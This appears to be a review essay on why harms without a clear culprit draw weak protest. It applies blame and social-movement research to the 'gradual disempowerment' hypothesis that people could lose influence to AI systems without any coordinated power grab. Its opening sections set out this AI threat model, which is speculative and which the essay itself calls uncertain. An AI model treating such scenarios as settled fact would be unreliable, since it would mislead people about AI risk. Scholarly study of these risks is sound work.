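# Blame and the missing antagonist: mobilizing against harms that no one in particular causes

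## What is a harm without an antagonist?

A diffuse harm is one that many actors, or a whole system, produce together, with no single contribution that looks decisive. Smog over a city of commuters is an example. Such harms often lack an antagonist, meaning a person or organization that people can name as responsible and act against. Scholars of blame and protest have some reason to think that this makes diffuse harms harder to organize against. The question has recently come up in artificial intelligence (AI) research, where some researchers think that people could lose most of their influence over the economy, culture and the state without anyone setting out to take it from them. Whether people would resist such a loss may depend on whether they could identify someone to act against.

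Some losses of influence do have an antagonist. In 2010 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister of Turkey and later its president, won a referendum on two dozen constitutional changes. One of them, as Bermeo recounts in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), let the president name 14 of the 17 judges of the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister the power to appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts. A Turkish lawyer who objected to these changes could name who was responsible.

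Suppose a decade goes roughly as *Gradual disempowerment*, an introduction from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, describes. A financial firm adopts AI trading systems because they beat its human traders. Politicians take on AI advisers, who help them win elections. Households leave their budgets and much of their reading to an AI assistant. Some years later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI and the share price falls, and officials find that they don't understand the systems behind key public services well enough to change them. By the end, people have lost a good deal of say over how they live, and it is hard to identify anyone to blame.

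### The gradual disempowerment hypothesis

That decade follows the outline of the hypothesis that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues put forward in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because none of these systems could run without people. People control them explicitly, through voting and consumer choice, and tacitly, because the systems need human labor and thought. A state has much less reason to keep its citizens represented, for example, if its taxes come from AI profits instead of their work. As AI takes over the work, both kinds of control weaken. Managers and officials who keep employing humans lose ground to rivals who do not. Losses in one domain then lead to losses in others, until people can no longer recover their influence. Kulveit and colleagues hold that incremental gains in AI capability are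 enough to create a substantial risk of this outcome, "without any coordinated power-seeking".

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of several routes to catastrophe, disempowerment is permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it, so dependence on AI is not enough by itself. Organized resistance is one way to restore influence, so its strength matters to the hypothesis. Nobody can say with much confidence how likely the whole scenario is. 80,000 Hours, which wants more people to work on the problem, describes itself as very uncertain, and some critics doubt that handing decisions to AI would be a loss at all if the AI served people well.

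Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the obvious objection that humans would notice the harm and coordinate to stop it. They answer "Not necessarily" in *Position*, the version of their paper for the 2025 machine learning conference ICML, on the grounds that the pressures spread from one system to another. For example, people might use the state to protect their economic position. But the companies that gain from replacing workers would then have every incentive to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and success would make them richer still.

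This answer doesn't depend on blame. It would hold even if everyone knew who was at fault, and it identifies some candidates, such as companies that lobby against labor protections. The missing antagonist therefore adds a further argument, that people might fail to organize at all, well before anyone had enough wealth to defeat them. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a reply to the paper, comes closer to this argument when it points out that stopping the deployment of AI is far harder than pausing its development, because nations, firms and individuals all compete and all want the better tool. A campaign against deployment would have to press nearly everyone, including its own members, rather than the short list of companies and governments that a campaign to pause development has to press.

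### Democratic backsliding as the comparison

Democratic backsliding is the obvious comparison, because there too people lose political influence by degrees. Bermeo defines it as the state-led weakening or removal of any political institution on which a democracy depends. The term covers coups and election fraud as well as slower processes. The form that matters most here is executive aggrandizement, in which elected leaders legally weaken the checks on their own power one by one, through referendums, constitutional assemblies or friendly majorities in courts and legislatures. No one removes the head of government, and leaders can claim a democratic mandate for each change. In Ecuador, 82 percent of voters endorsed President Rafael Correa's proposal for a constitutional assembly, which went on to force the sitting Congress into permanent recess. Carnegie Endowment (2025) identifies many such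 cases over the past twenty years and sees clear signs of the same path in the United States during Donald Trump's second presidency.

Executive aggrandizement and gradual disempowerment both happen through small, mostly lawful steps, and both can be popular while they last. But aggrandizement has a leader, which makes it a useful test of how much a visible opponent helps people mobilize.

Democratic backsliding is not a clean test of how much an antagonist helps people mobilize, because it is often gradual. Bermeo warns that slow slides toward authoritarianism often lack "the bright spark that ignites an effective call to action", that changes to electoral rules may seem too arcane to bring out a crowd, and that resistance may be fragmented as a result. Haggard and Kaufman (2021) likewise argue in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* that incremental abuses divide and disorient oppositions.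 If resistance to an Erdoğan or a Correa is often weak, then some of the weakness one might expect in the AI case comes from slowness and would remain even if there were a villain.

### Five ways to lack an antagonist

Several quite different situations go under the description "there is nobody to blame", and they leave an organizer with different amounts to work with.

Sometimes people are harmed even though nobody did wrong. A town builds a bypass to take lorries off its main street, and the café on the old road closes because it has lost its passing trade. The planners did their job and the drivers took the quicker road, but the owner has lost her living. Much of the AI decade looks like this up close. As 80,000 Hours stresses, the first firms and politicians to adopt AI systems succeed, and their rivals copy them for ordinary reasons.

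In other cases, many people each contribute a little to the harm. A blood test goes unread because the laboratory, the receptionist and two doctors all assumed that someone else had telephoned the patient. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980) described it in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible, and he returned to it for large organizations in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). On the standard view, he explains, a person is responsible for an outcome if their act or omission caused it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. The usual test of cause is whether the outcome would have happened anyway. This test fails in large organizations because an official can often say, truthfully, that someone else would have done the same. If that excuse is valid for one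 official, it is valid for all of them, and no one is responsible. Firms have the same excuse under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, because a firm that declines to automate loses its place to one that automates.

Thompson repairs the test by counting an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. This covers an official whose colleague would have signed the same order. It does not clearly cover harms that accumulate from contributions too small to suffice alone. *Being implicated*, a philosophical paper on guilt and indignation, describes such a case. After an earthquake, three passersby, unaware of one another, hear a man calling from under a fallen beam, and all three walk on. Two of them together could have freed him, but one could not. No single passerby's indifference explains his death, since he would have died even if she alone had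 stopped, yet it seems fitting to be indignant at each of them over it. A firm that hands its purchasing to an AI system is in a position somewhat like each passerby's, though it may not have ignored a cry for help.

Thompson thinks there can be a culprit even when many people contributed to a harm. Whether people find one depends partly on how they describe the harm. Perhaps no individual caused the environmental damage from the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but some individuals probably failed to take the usual safety precautions in drilling the well. Investigators may also be reluctant to blame individuals. The ten-member commission that Congress set up after the attacks of September 11, 2001 produced a 567-page report but declined to judge the individuals who had made the key decisions. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission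 apart". Even so, Thompson concedes that the damage usually exceeds the sum of the blame that individuals deserve. He considers it a dead end to stop there, for "if everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything about it". He proposes, in effect, to create a possible antagonist by appointing overseers in advance, with the duty to watch an organization's structure and to change it or recommend changes, so that people know whom to blame after the next failure.

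Other harms do have a culprit, but a hidden one. For example, the bakeries in a town secretly agree to raise their prices, and their customers blame inflation. A journalist with the right document can expose the bakeries and give customers someone to blame, which is not possible with the bypass or the unread blood test.

In other cases, a machine or a market causes the harm. A scoring program turns down a family's loan, or rents rise with demand until the family has to move. People wrote the program and people pay the rents, but none of them decided on this outcome for the family. The harm can be traced to people without being traced to anyone in particular. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* gives the example of an algorithm whose bias is already present in the English language. Responsibility for that bias would seem to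 fall on all English speakers, past and present.

Finally, the victims may help cause the harm, as every driver stuck in a traffic jam does. AI may put workers in the same position. According to *Who's in Charge* (2026), a paper on how people use AI assistants in everyday life, workers will probably face competition from teams of humans and AI before they face it from autonomous AI. A worker who relies on an assistant to keep up belongs to such a team. She adds to the pressure on other workers while facing it herself, which makes it awkward for her to protest against it.

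Gradual disempowerment mixes nearly all of these kinds of missing antagonist. Only the hidden culprit is marginal to it, though companies that lobby in private might fit that description. When someone calls the scenario "a harm without a villain", evidence about one kind of missing antagonist, such as anger at machines, may therefore not apply to another, such as guilt about one's own part.

### From a missing opponent to weak resistance

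The thesis to test is that when a harm has no visible opponent, people's blame becomes less specific, which leaves them less angry and without a clear demand, and so they organize less. Blame specificity here means how definitely a person can say who caused a problem or who ought to solve it. These are separate judgments. A flood victim may hold nobody responsible for the rain but hold the government responsible for the dykes.

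One can reject the premise that a gradual loss of influence to AI would have no visible opponent. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticizes gradual scenarios for showing a society that slides toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He points to the Luddites, who broke power looms in England in 1811–1812, to the Swing Riots against threshing machines two decades later, and to the American screenwriters whose union contested the use of AI in 2023. He also expects the people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", against whom the losers could define themselves. The historical cases are weaker support than they look. A textile worker could find the loom, and the mill it stood in had an owner, so little can be learned from the Luddites about harms that no one in particular causes. Jedlička also grants that the direct impact of the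 machine-breakers was often short-lived. His prediction about loyalists is harder to dismiss, because it does not require the loyalists to have caused the harm.

He makes a related point about layoffs that bears on the first link. Whether AI really caused them, he writes, matters less than who or what the public comes to regard as responsible. If so, the visibility of an opponent depends less on the true causes than on the causal story people accept, meaning their account of what caused the problem and whether anyone meant it. The link would fail if people facing a diffuse harm settled on a definite culprit about as often as people facing an ordinary one, even if they were wrong. Misdirected blame, which falls on a group or actor that contributed little to the harm, would still give people an opponent, though it might direct their resistance where it is useless.

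The step from vague blame to weak feeling makes two claims, one about anger and one about demands, and either could be true without the other. Experiments would count against the claim about anger if they found that the same injury made people equally angry whether a person, a program or nobody in particular inflicted it. The passersby case suggests that indignation without a decisive wrongdoer can at least be reasonable, but whether people feel it is a question for psychologists. The flood victim shows that a person can want something definite from the government without accusing anyone of causing the flood. If diffuse harms regularly produced demands of that kind, vague blame for the cause would matter much less.

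Large, effective movements that never had a villain would count against the last link, as would well-known culprits whom hardly anyone opposed. The direction of causation is also unclear. Organizers spend much of their effort telling people who is to blame, so people may blame a specific culprit because a movement has reached them, rather than joining because they already blamed one. A survey in which protesters name culprits more readily than other people would fit both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers have to change whom people blame and observe what they do, or follow the same people from before the movement reached them.

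Even if all the links held, a harm without an antagonist would not necessarily be more dangerous. An opponent gives people a target but also fights back. By Bermeo's account, more than eighty journalists lost their jobs during Turkey's Gezi Park protests of 2013. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a skeptical commentary on Kulveit and colleagues, argues that in an AI takeover or a coup, powerful AIs or humans push hard for the outcome, so resistance may fail. Weak resistance to a process that few people defend could achieve more than strong resistance to a determined president. How much this helps depends on the spreading pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because competition between firms and states can wear down a protest even if nobody deliberately opposes it.

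## How does a harm come to be seen as someone's fault?

Most hardships never lead to an accusation. The sociology of law article *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes three steps from a hardship to an open dispute. Naming is when a person comes to see an experience as an injury. Blaming is when she decides that another person or organization is at fault for it. Claiming is when she takes her complaint to that party and asks for a remedy. If the party refuses, offers less or stalls, the two are in dispute.

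Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation long took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years in the job. Asbestosis, the lung disease that the fibres cause, became an acknowledged disease and a basis for compensation only when the workers came to see their breathing as a problem. A worker who then holds his employer or the insulation's manufacturer responsible has a grievance, and if he asks either of them to pay, he makes a claim.

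Only a small fraction of injuries become disputes, and most drop out early. Some people don't realize they have been injured. Others do but blame no one, or complain to their friends and never to the party they think responsible. Felstiner and colleagues suspect that the first stage, naming, matters most, because the amount of conflict in a society may depend more on what people recognize as an injury than on anything they decide later. This is hard to test. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, a critical discussion of this line of research, points out that the three stages of naming, blaming and claiming are indistinct and that researchers cannot record many of the injuries that nobody perceives. Felstiner and colleagues themselves note that a researcher who asks shipyard workers about their symptoms may cause them to notice that they are ill.

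Blame also affects whether people see themselves as injured. Felstiner and colleagues draw on attribution theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people explain events. People who blame themselves for an experience are less likely to see it as an injury, and less likely to complain if they do. They are more likely to do both if they blame someone else, particularly someone who seems to have caused the trouble on purpose. So a person who can find nobody at fault may stop thinking of herself as injured.

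People can organize against a harm that has no culprit. Felstiner and colleagues make fault part of the definition of a grievance, which excludes any complaint "against no one in particular (about the weather, or perhaps inflation)". A shopper who is furious about inflation has no grievance in their sense, but she can still join a march about prices. The definition also requires her to believe that something might be done, so it combines responsibility for the cause with responsibility for the remedy. In practice the two often overlap. For example, a flood victim who comes to blame the government for neglecting the dykes does have a grievance.

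With gradual disempowerment, naming the harm may be as hard as blaming someone for it. A household that hands its budget to an AI assistant saves some work and may not feel any loss at the time.

### Four causal stories

Felstiner and colleagues write mainly about individuals and their lawyers. The political scientist Deborah Stone took up a similar question about whole publics in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989). She argues that a condition people put up with becomes a problem someone ought to fix when somebody tells a causal story that presents it as a matter of human control rather than fate. She sorts causal stories by whether the action that led to the harm was deliberate and whether anyone intended the consequences.

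| | Intended consequences | Unintended consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Purposeful action** | Intentional: someone meant to do it | Inadvertent: someone acted on purpose but did not foresee or care about the result |
| **Unguided action** | Mechanical: a machine, or a person acting like one, carried out someone else's plan | Accidental: nature, chance or a machine out of control did it |

The mechanical cell of Stone's grid covers cases like that of a clerk who follows a rulebook to the letter. He exercises no will of his own, but the people who wrote the rules get the result they wanted. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter of a public administration textbook, gives such strict officials as an example of mechanical cause, and cigarette makers who kept selling after they had evidence of harm as an example of intentional cause. It also classes Hawaii's false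 missile alert of 2018 as mechanical, because officials blamed a flaw in the alert system for the slow correction. On Stone's grid, a machine that malfunctions fits better under accident, since nobody intended the result. The distinction is relevant to AI because what software does reflects someone's intention only when it works as designed.

Suppose a mail-order company, the largest employer in its town, replaces its two hundred clerks with software. Townspeople could tell any of the four stories about this and still agree that the clerks have lost their jobs.

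The clerks' union tells the intentional story. Its officers say that the directors had wanted to get rid of the clerks since a strike three years earlier, and bought the software to do it. The union blames the directors, demands that they rehire or compensate the clerks, and calls for a boycott until they do.

The local newspaper tells an inadvertent story, in which the directors bought the software to shorten delays and expected to move the clerks to other work, which then failed to appear. Readers who believe this will think the directors careless, and will probably ask for milder things, such as redundancy pay, retraining and a rule that firms must study the effect on their staff before they buy such a system. But an inadvertent story can also blame the clerks for failing to see what was coming and learning no new skills, and then nobody demands anything of the company.

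The site manager prefers the mechanical story. She says that head office requires every branch to automate any task that software does more cheaply, and that the software did what its designers built it to do. Blame then shifts from her to whoever wrote the rule or designed the system, who may work in another city or for another company. The clerks would have to demand that the rule be changed or that someone on site be able to overrule it.

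Finally, the mayor says that technology is changing everywhere and that the town has been unlucky, much as if a flood had closed the warehouse. In this accidental story, nobody is to blame. The clerks can ask for a hardship fund as help, but they have no claim to redress. The company may even earn some gratitude by paying into the fund.

Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, has mostly inadvertent and mechanical causes. Firms adopt AI on purpose without intending people to lose influence, and AI systems then carry out the firms' plans. Competition is harder to classify. If the mail-order company automated because its rivals had, each firm acted deliberately, but none wanted the town to decline. Stone puts such causes in a separate category, complex causes, which lie in whole systems or institutions.

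### The contest over the story

Stone explains that people can use a causal story politically to assign responsibility, so that somebody has to stop an activity, pay for it or face punishment. They can also use it to give authority to whoever offers to fix the problem, and to bring together people who discover that the same agent has harmed them. A causal story is most useful to accusers in all these ways when it establishes intent, because someone who caused a harm on purpose could have refrained and presumably knows how to stop.

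People accused of causing a harm try to present it as an accident, which would end the search for a culprit. If the facts don't allow that, they can say that the harm was inadvertent and that they meant well. Their critics can still argue, without proving malice, that the accused knew the risk and accepted it. Companies that automate offices could face this charge. The more widely researchers publish warnings about gradual disempowerment, the less convincingly these companies can claim that they didn't know.

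Another defence is to say, without denying any facts, that the problem is too complex to be anyone's fault. In 2013 New York City tried to limit sugary drinks to sixteen ounces to reduce obesity. As Maricopa Community Colleges' *Establishing Causality* explains, opponents of such a measure can accept that sugar contributes to obesity and still bring up lack of exercise, poor diet, genetics and the environment, until the problem looks too large to deal with. Policymakers who are short of time and money may then settle for a partial remedy or do nothing. Stone thinks complex explanations are of little use in politics, because they identify no single point of control and no one who could plausibly take responsibility. Reformers sometimes cite complexity too, to argue that only sweeping change will work, but that is a lot to ask for.

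However, people may not be content with a complex explanation for long. In *Culpable Causation*, Alicke (1992) found in four psychological studies that when several forces combine to produce a bad outcome, people pick the most blameworthy act as the main cause. In one study, participants read about a driver who had an accident while speeding home. Although his motive had no effect on the collision, they cited him as the primary cause more often if he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents.

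Alicke's result suggests that when a harm has many causes, people will still tend to blame whichever contributor behaved worst, even if that contributor did little more of the damage than others. If the directors of the mail-order company took large bonuses in the year of the layoffs, they would be easier to blame than a rival that automated faster and more discreetly. Such blame is partly misdirected. However, the accident in Alicke's study had an actor whose motives participants could compare, and a harm that comes only from ordinary, decent motives might give people no one to single out.

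The accepted story about a harm can also change over time. *Measles, Media and Memory*, a study of newspaper coverage, traces measles through three of Stone's types. Soon after the vaccine arrived, journalists still presented measles as an accident of nature, though now an avoidable one. Later they attributed its persistence to inadvertent human failings, such as parents not understanding the value of vaccination and politicians not realizing that budget cuts would spread disease. Most recently, they wrote about people who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. Once the vaccine had made measles avoidable, journalists could ask who had failed to avoid it. If someone devised a workable way to keep people in control of AI-run institutions, failing to adopt it might become a fault in the same way.

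### Indignation and its target

To be organized against a harm, people have to care about it as well as accept a story about its cause. For *Talking Politics* (1992), the sociologist William Gamson recorded 37 small groups, 188 working people in all, discussing issues such as nuclear power and troubled industries. One ingredient of a political outlook that supports collective action is what he calls an injustice frame, a way of seeing a situation that includes moral indignation as well as a judgment about what is fair. An injustice frame requires human actors who bear some responsibility for the suffering. These actors can be corporations or government agencies, and they needn't be malicious. Gamson thinks greed or mere indifference may be enough to make people indignant.

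Gamson argues that when people trace their troubles to impersonal forces such as "the system" or human nature, anger comes to seem foolish and they make the best of what they cannot change. He thinks an injustice frame needs a concrete target, even if it is the wrong one. This is the clearest theoretical statement of why a missing antagonist should weaken resistance, but it rests more on his reasoning about emotion than on a test in which he varied the target. He also warns that organizers who personalize a problem may lose sight of the structures behind it and direct anger at whoever is easiest to hate. He advises connecting the large forces to particular people who can do something about them. The clerks' union might follow this advice by campaigning against the executives who wrote the automation rule, while explaining to its members how competition made the rule attractive.

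In *Ideology, Frame Resonance, and Participant Mobilization*, David Snow and Robert Benford (1988) use the term "diagnostic framing" for identifying what is wrong and who or what is to blame. A movement must also propose a remedy and give people a reason to act. Members of a movement often disagree about the diagnosis. Peace activists in the 1980s agreed that nuclear weapons were a threat but disagreed about whether its root was technological, political, economic or moral, so they wanted different remedies. The same problem can arise when a harm has several plausible culprits, as it could have for Russian workers whose wages went unpaid in the 1990s. In a later review, Benford and Snow doubted that every movement has an injustice frame, and gave religious and self-help movements as likely exceptions. Movements for political or economic change, the kind relevant here, nearly always seem to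 have one.

### What the news does to blame

Most people learn about public problems from the news, and the way journalists tell a story affects whom the audience holds responsible. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar tested this in experiments reported in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991). He distinguished episodic news, which covers a particular event or person, from thematic news, which covers general conditions, for example with statistics or a discussion of policy. He assigned residents of Long Island, New York, to watch a television newscast with either an episodic or a thematic report on an issue such as poverty. He then asked them in open-ended questions what caused the problem and what would cure it.

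In Iyengar's experiments, viewers who watched a news story about a particular poor person tended to hold the poor responsible for their own poverty, while those who watched a report on poverty in general tended to hold society and the government responsible. Iyengar concluded that episodic news, which covers particular cases and dominated American television, shielded politicians from blame. The effect varied by issue, and unemployment seems to have been an exception, since viewers mostly attributed it to economic conditions after either kind of report. He measured opinions shortly after a single broadcast, so we can't tell from the experiments how long the effect lasts.

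Iyengar and Gamson appear to disagree, because in these experiments the abstract report made viewers look beyond the individual. But the individual in an episodic story about poverty is the victim, so viewers looking for someone responsible find only the poor person. An episodic story can have the opposite effect if it also shows the culprit. Felstiner and colleagues describe a Chicago television program in which a woman talked about being strip-searched by police during a routine traffic stop and winning damages. Hundreds of women then telephoned the station with similar stories. In their interpretation, her legal victory had turned shame into outrage. A report on a clerk who was made redundant could have either effect, depending on whether it follows her through job interviews or shows the directors who made the decision.

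A viewer of thematic news who holds "society" responsible may have no idea whom to press, since society is hardly an antagonist. Government is more useful to an organizer because it has offices, elections and a duty to provide remedies.

A recent experiment shows that it can be difficult to shift blame onto a culprit people already know. Murad, Medero and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory Research to Build Narrative Power*, worked with a community organizing group in Colorado and recruited 1,587 American adults online. Some participants read a message that praised American health care and emphasized personal responsibility. Others read one of two stories that named a villain, one about the cost of care and the other about its complexity. A control group read nothing. On a five-point scale, people who read the cost story blamed patients less for the system's problems than the control group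 did (2.05 against 2.33), but blamed the medical industry about as much (4.20 against 4.15). The stories seem to have reduced blame of patients more than they increased blame of the industry, perhaps because people already blamed the industry so much.

Each story also contained shared values, a vision of change and a call to action, so the effect can't be attributed to naming a villain alone. Readers of the different messages did not differ significantly in their average intention to take part in ten forms of collective action, although they did differ on a few of them.

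### How officials and firms avoid blame

People who might become antagonists have good reason to intervene in this process. R. Kent Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argues that politicians often care more about escaping blame than about winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. The strategies he lists include keeping an awkward choice off the agenda, handing it to somebody else, finding a scapegoat, and uniting behind one position so that opponents can't single anyone out. Politicians can also limit their own discretion. For example, a legislature that links pensions to prices by a formula no longer has to vote on them each year, so no member has to answer for the result.

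Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) groups methods of avoiding blame into three kinds. Presentational strategies are excuses, spin and changes of subject. In agency strategies, a minister or executive arranges in advance for someone else to take the blame, for example by contracting out a service. Policy strategies involve choosing rules and procedures that leave officials little discretion, so that they can say they followed protocol.

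In Stone's terms, agency and policy strategies turn an intentional story into a mechanical one, and decision-making software suits both strategies. A company that buys a system to select staff for dismissal gets a vendor to share the blame and a procedure to point to, even if no one planned it that way. Hood also warns that delegated blame can return to whoever delegated it, because the public may keep holding a minister responsible for what a contractor does in her name.

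Firms can also shift blame onto the people who suffer the harm. When the World Health Organization invited comments on its strategy against the harmful use of alcohol, private companies and their allies wrote most of the submissions that attributed the harm to individual choice. They argued that a minority of people fail to drink "responsibly" because they are ignorant or lack low-alcohol drinks. According to *A Framing Analysis of Consultation Submissions on the WHO Global Strategy*, none of the submissions defined responsible drinking. An employer could similarly claim that its clerks had failed to adapt, without saying what would have counted as adapting.

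Even a real remedy can remove blame. Felstiner and colleagues suggest that workers' compensation, which American states enacted early in the twentieth century as the solution to industrial accidents, may have helped persuade workers to rely on their employers for safety and give up their claims to control the workplace. The town's hardship fund might have a similar effect, meeting some of the clerks' needs but making it harder for them to ask who should decide what the company does with its software.

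## Does having a specific culprit lead people to protest?

For much of the 1990s, Russian employers paid their workers late or not at all. According to the political scientist Debra Javeline's *Protest and the Politics of Blame* (2003), the crisis at its worst involved some $10 billion in unpaid wages and about 70 percent of the workforce. Most of these workers did not protest. RFE/RL's *Why Don't Russians Rebel?* (1999) reports that pollsters for the US Information Agency found that only 7 percent of Russians said they had joined a political rally or demonstration, and only 4 percent that they had gone on strike. Javeline concluded that workers who protested could say more definitely whom to blame than those who did not.

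### Unpaid wages in Russia

A teacher in a provincial town might go five months without a salary. Her school can't pay her because the town hasn't sent the money. The town blames Moscow, which is short of revenue because factories haven't paid their taxes, and the factories say they can't pay because the government hasn't paid for the goods it bought from them. Javeline lists many other possible culprits, including the president, his cabinet, the legislature, foreign governments and the unpaid workers themselves. She thinks there may be a true account of who is responsible, but that what people believe matters more for protest.

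The wage arrears were a diffuse harm in most respects, but each unpaid worker knew how much her employer owed her. Under gradual disempowerment, people might not notice a loss at all, so blame would probably be even harder to place.

Javeline's explanation is that vague blame makes protest harder. A worker who blames only her factory's director can try to judge whether he is likely to retaliate and whether he has any money. A worker who blames no one in particular has to make that judgment about each possible target. Otherwise she can pick one more or less at random, protest against several at once, or march without naming anybody, all of which take more effort and have less certain results. She may not get as far as weighing the risks, because they depend on the target. A powerful government might punish her, while a weak or sympathetic employer might not.

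Gamson would expect the same result for a different reason, since he thinks vague blame makes anger seem foolish. If people stay home because finding the right target takes too much work, an organizer can find it and tell them. It may be harder to revive the indignation of people who have already decided to make the best of things.

Javeline (2003), in *The Role of Blame in Collective Action*, tested whether specific blame leads to protest, using a nationwide survey of 2,026 Russian adults from 1998, at the height of the wage arrears crisis. Respondents could be specific about the source of the arrears or about who could end them. Protest included strikes, demonstrations and similar acts. The small minority whose blame was specific had protested more than the others. In her book, she finds that this result holds up against economic, psychological, cultural and organizational explanations.

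The sociologist Simon Clarke, in a critical review of Javeline's *Protest and the Politics of Blame*, accepts that people with a specific culprit in mind were substantially more likely to have protested. But protest was rare, so even with a large relative difference, most people still did not protest. If specific blame doubled a person's chance of having gone on strike from 4 to 8 percent, for example, 92 of every 100 people who blamed someone specific would still not have struck. Javeline calls protest a low-probability event, because anyone can stay at home and still benefit if the protesters win.

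Some of the rival explanations contradict one another. One holds that Russian workers were too poor to risk losing the housing, child care and medical treatment that came with their jobs, and another that they earned enough in the shadow economy to manage without their wages. Low confidence in protest is a better candidate, and the agency's pollsters found that overwhelming majorities doubted protest would do any good. Javeline answers that this doubt was almost universal, so even if every confident Russian had protested, they would have been only a minority of the protesters. Teachers kept striking although they had little leverage and won few concessions.

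In the survey, Russians who could single out someone able to solve the problem also protested more than those who could not. This is encouraging for anyone organizing against a harm without an antagonist, because a government can have the power to fix something it did not cause. But the Russian evidence only partly supports that hope, because the candidates for fixing the arrears were mostly the same ministries, local authorities and managers suspected of causing them. A worker who looked to the government for her wages may well have blamed it too.

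Organizers made more difference to people whose blame was vague than to people whose blame was specific, although Javeline also expects people with a specific target to be easier to win over. Presumably many of those with a specific target needed little persuading, while organizers could supply a target to people who lacked one. Few organizers in Russia tried to mobilize people. RFE/RL reported that a trade union in the workplace more than doubled the likelihood that employees would strike or protest, but the official unions relied on the federal government to keep their assets and privileges. Only 6 percent of employed Russians said that a member of the Communist Party had asked them to join a protest.

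It is less clear that organizers succeeded by naming a target. Clarke points out that the trade unions accused nobody in their national protests of March 1997 and April 1998. The official slogans called for work, pay and social guarantees in 1997 and for the full payment of wages in 1998, although many demonstrators carried placards demanding the president's resignation. Clarke grants that a definite target might have brought out more people. But he doubts that anyone who has been on a protest could take Javeline's account of costs and benefits seriously, because it leaves out the symbolism of marching and the release it brings. He also considers Russian protest over wages extensive by international standards, which makes the passivity she set out to explain look less puzzling.

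Javeline also argues that complicated grievances bring out fewer people than simple ones, but she does not test this. Her survey compares people who lived through the same crisis and understood it differently, so it can't show that a harm with tangled causes provokes less protest than one with an obvious culprit. The worry about gradual disempowerment depends on that claim, and testing it requires comparing different grievances.

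### Russians in Kyrgyzstan and Latvia

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 turned millions of Russians into minorities in new states. In *Emotion and Blame in Collective Action*, Commercio (2009) asked why Russians in Latvia protested while Russians in Kyrgyzstan, who also felt mistreated, did not. She interviewed 50 Russians in Bishkek and 40 in Riga who planned to stay, as well as people planning to emigrate and the leaders of Russian organizations.

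In Bishkek, 80.5 percent of the answers about how the Soviet collapse had affected Russians concerned informal practices that favored the Kyrgyz at work. Two-thirds of the interviewees there said that their rights were oppressed. These practices were the habits of many managers in many institutions, and no law required them and no single agency ran them. The government had made Russian an official language, helped to create a Slavic university and set up an assembly where minorities could talk to officials. Russian organizations worked with the government. They arranged scholarships and promoted Russian culture, and they did not try to mobilize their members.

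In Riga, 58 percent of the answers concerned legislation. Latvia had required many Russians to apply for citizenship and pass a language test, and a 1999 law restricted the use of Russian in public life. The government then required state schools for minorities to teach 60 percent of classroom hours in Latvian from September 2004. Ten thousand people demonstrated against the school policy in May 2003, thirty thousand gathered outside the presidential palace in February 2004, and fifty thousand demonstrated on 1 May, the day Latvia joined the European Union. Commercio argues that Russians in Kyrgyzstan, unlike those in Latvia, had no government to blame for their troubles, so their leaders had little they could use to make people angry enough to march.

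The spread of AI resembles the Kyrgyz case more than it does the Russian arrears. A Russian engineer in Bishkek who sees a less qualified Kyrgyz colleague promoted can be angry with his manager, as a clerk might be with the manager who replaced her with software. Neither manager set national policy, and removing either would change very little for anyone else.

The comparison has some weaknesses as evidence that blame drives protest. Commercio notes that the Latvian government was an obvious culprit throughout the 1990s, yet large protests broke out only in 2003. She explains the timing by emotion. The school policy made Russians fear having to assimilate, and the first big demonstration gave them hope, partly because the authorities allowed it. The protests ended in despair after the policy took effect on schedule. Tens of thousands of people came out only once this known culprit posed a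 particular threat with a set date.

Blame was not the only difference between the two countries. Russians in Latvia could demand the repeal of a law, while those in Kyrgyzstan faced informal favoritism, which has no text to repeal. The Kyrgyz government also made concessions, which may have reduced anger as well as making it less clear who was at fault. Commercio leaves open whether Russians in Latvia simply had stronger grievances. She deals better with the suggestion that the angriest Russians had already left Kyrgyzstan. The Russian population there fell by 34 percent between 1989 and 1999, against 22 percent in Latvia, but the people she interviewed who had stayed were plainly unhappy. A comparison of only two countries cannot separate the effect of a visible culprit from the effect of a policy with a start date.

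### Anger, efficacy and a shared opponent

Social psychologists usually study protest without treating blame as a separate factor. Their most widely used account is the social identity model of collective action, which Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears proposed in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (2008). In this model, people are more likely to act together if they feel their group is suffering an injustice, if they believe the group can do something about it (which psychologists call efficacy), and if they identify with the group. Identification also strengthens the other two factors, because people who care about a group feel wrongs against it more keenly and have more faith in what it can do.

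Van Zomeren and his co-authors pooled 182 results from earlier research and found that collective action correlated with perceived injustice (about 0.35), efficacy (0.34) and identity (0.38). Psychologists consider correlations of this size moderate. Taken alone, each predictor accounts for roughly 12 to 14 percent of the differences between people. Many of the studies measured people's willingness to act rather than what they did.

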